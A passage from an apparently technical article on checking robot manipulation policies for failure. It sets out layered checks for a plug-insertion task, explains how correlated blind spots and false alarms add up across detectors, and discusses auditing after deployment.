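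Repeating the same evaluation revealed a different problem, which testing the judge on stored images would not have revealed. Open $\pi_0$'s measured success rate began to fall after about eight hours of continuous work. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to overheating motors and now rest the robots for 20 minutes every six hours.

### A layered design for picking and inserting

Suppose a robot has to take a labeled plug from a tray and push it into a particular socket until it latches. No single signal covers every way this can fail, so the design needs at least one suitable check for each:

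| Failure | Signal that shows it | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plug | Barcode compared with the instruction | Before the grasp |
| Missed grasp | Gap between the fingers | After the fingers close |
| Dropped plug | Change in the finger gap | During the move |
| Erratic motion | Disagreement between successive plans | At every round of planning |
| Stalled robot | A timer for each step | Throughout |
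| Jammed plug | Rising force with little travel | During insertion |
| Unlatched plug | Movement under a gentle pull | Before release |
| Wrong socket | Camera view of the panel | After the arm retreats |
| Another plug knocked loose | Images of the panel from before and after | After the arm retreats |

The robot should report success only when the checks confirm that the right plug is latched in the right socket and the other plugs are undisturbed. The policy's own claim of success isn't one of these checks. If a reading is missing, the result is unknown. The robot should pause and look if it moves erratically or stalls, but neither is enough to determine the outcome, because the policy may recover.

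A false pass partway through a task can do more damage than a false alarm. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studied systems in which a VLM gives commands to a VLA and a success detector decides when each command is complete. Corrupting 10% of the detector's answers did no harm. At higher rates, false passes drastically reduced performance, probably because the VLM moved on to the next command too early. In the plug task, if the detector wrongly passed the grasp, the robot would move to the socket with an empty gripper.

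The systems handled missed successes better, because a later check could correct them. According to the study, a real detector may repeat the same mistake at successive checks, so running it again is not equivalent to using a second detector.

### When the checks share a blind spot

Suppose three checks all look for the same failures, and each catches 80% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a failure is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%.

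Now suppose all three are blind to the same tenth of failures. Each still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one in nine of the rest. The share that all three miss is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

or about 10%, more than twelve times the independent figure. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would barely help.

False alarms add up too, as they do across several cameras. If each check wrongly flags 5% of successes, independently of the others, the result depends on how many have to agree before the robot raises an alarm:

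| Alarm when | Failures missed, independent errors | Failures missed, shared blind spot | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check objects | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two object | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 48.8% | 36.8% | 0.01% |

If the checks' errors are independent, requiring two checks to flag a failure before raising an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms but misses far more failures. Römer and colleagues suggest letting either of their two signals trigger an alarm when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items. For a robot that rarely fails, most of those alarms will be false.

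The same problem affects the nine checks in the plug design. If each independently flags 2% of successes, together they will flag about 17%. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 5%, the developer can allow each check about 0.56%. This works even if their false alarms are related, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. But setting one check's threshold that strictly by conformal prediction takes at least 179 successful attempts. An easier option is to take a second look with a different sensor when a check's result is uncertain, before stopping the robot.

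To find a shared blind spot, the developer should run every check on the same natural failures and count those that all of them miss. If three checks each miss 20 of 100 failures and their errors are independent, all three should miss about one of the same failures. If they all miss the same ten, the developer should look at what those ten have in common. In FailBench, the judges often misjudged the same attempts, which is probably why voting helped so little.

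In the plug task, a plug that stops 2 mm short of its latch would pass the barcode, finger-gap and camera checks, but the pull test could detect the fault.

Testing has to continue once the robot is in use, and it has to include attempts that raised no alarm, because those include the missed failures. Suppose the robot fails 5% of the time, and the combined checks miss 10% of failures and flag 14.3% of successes. About 6 in every 1,000 attempts that pass the checks will be failures. Someone who inspects 100 of these attempts at random has roughly an even chance of finding no failures, so finding none is weak evidence that the checks still work.
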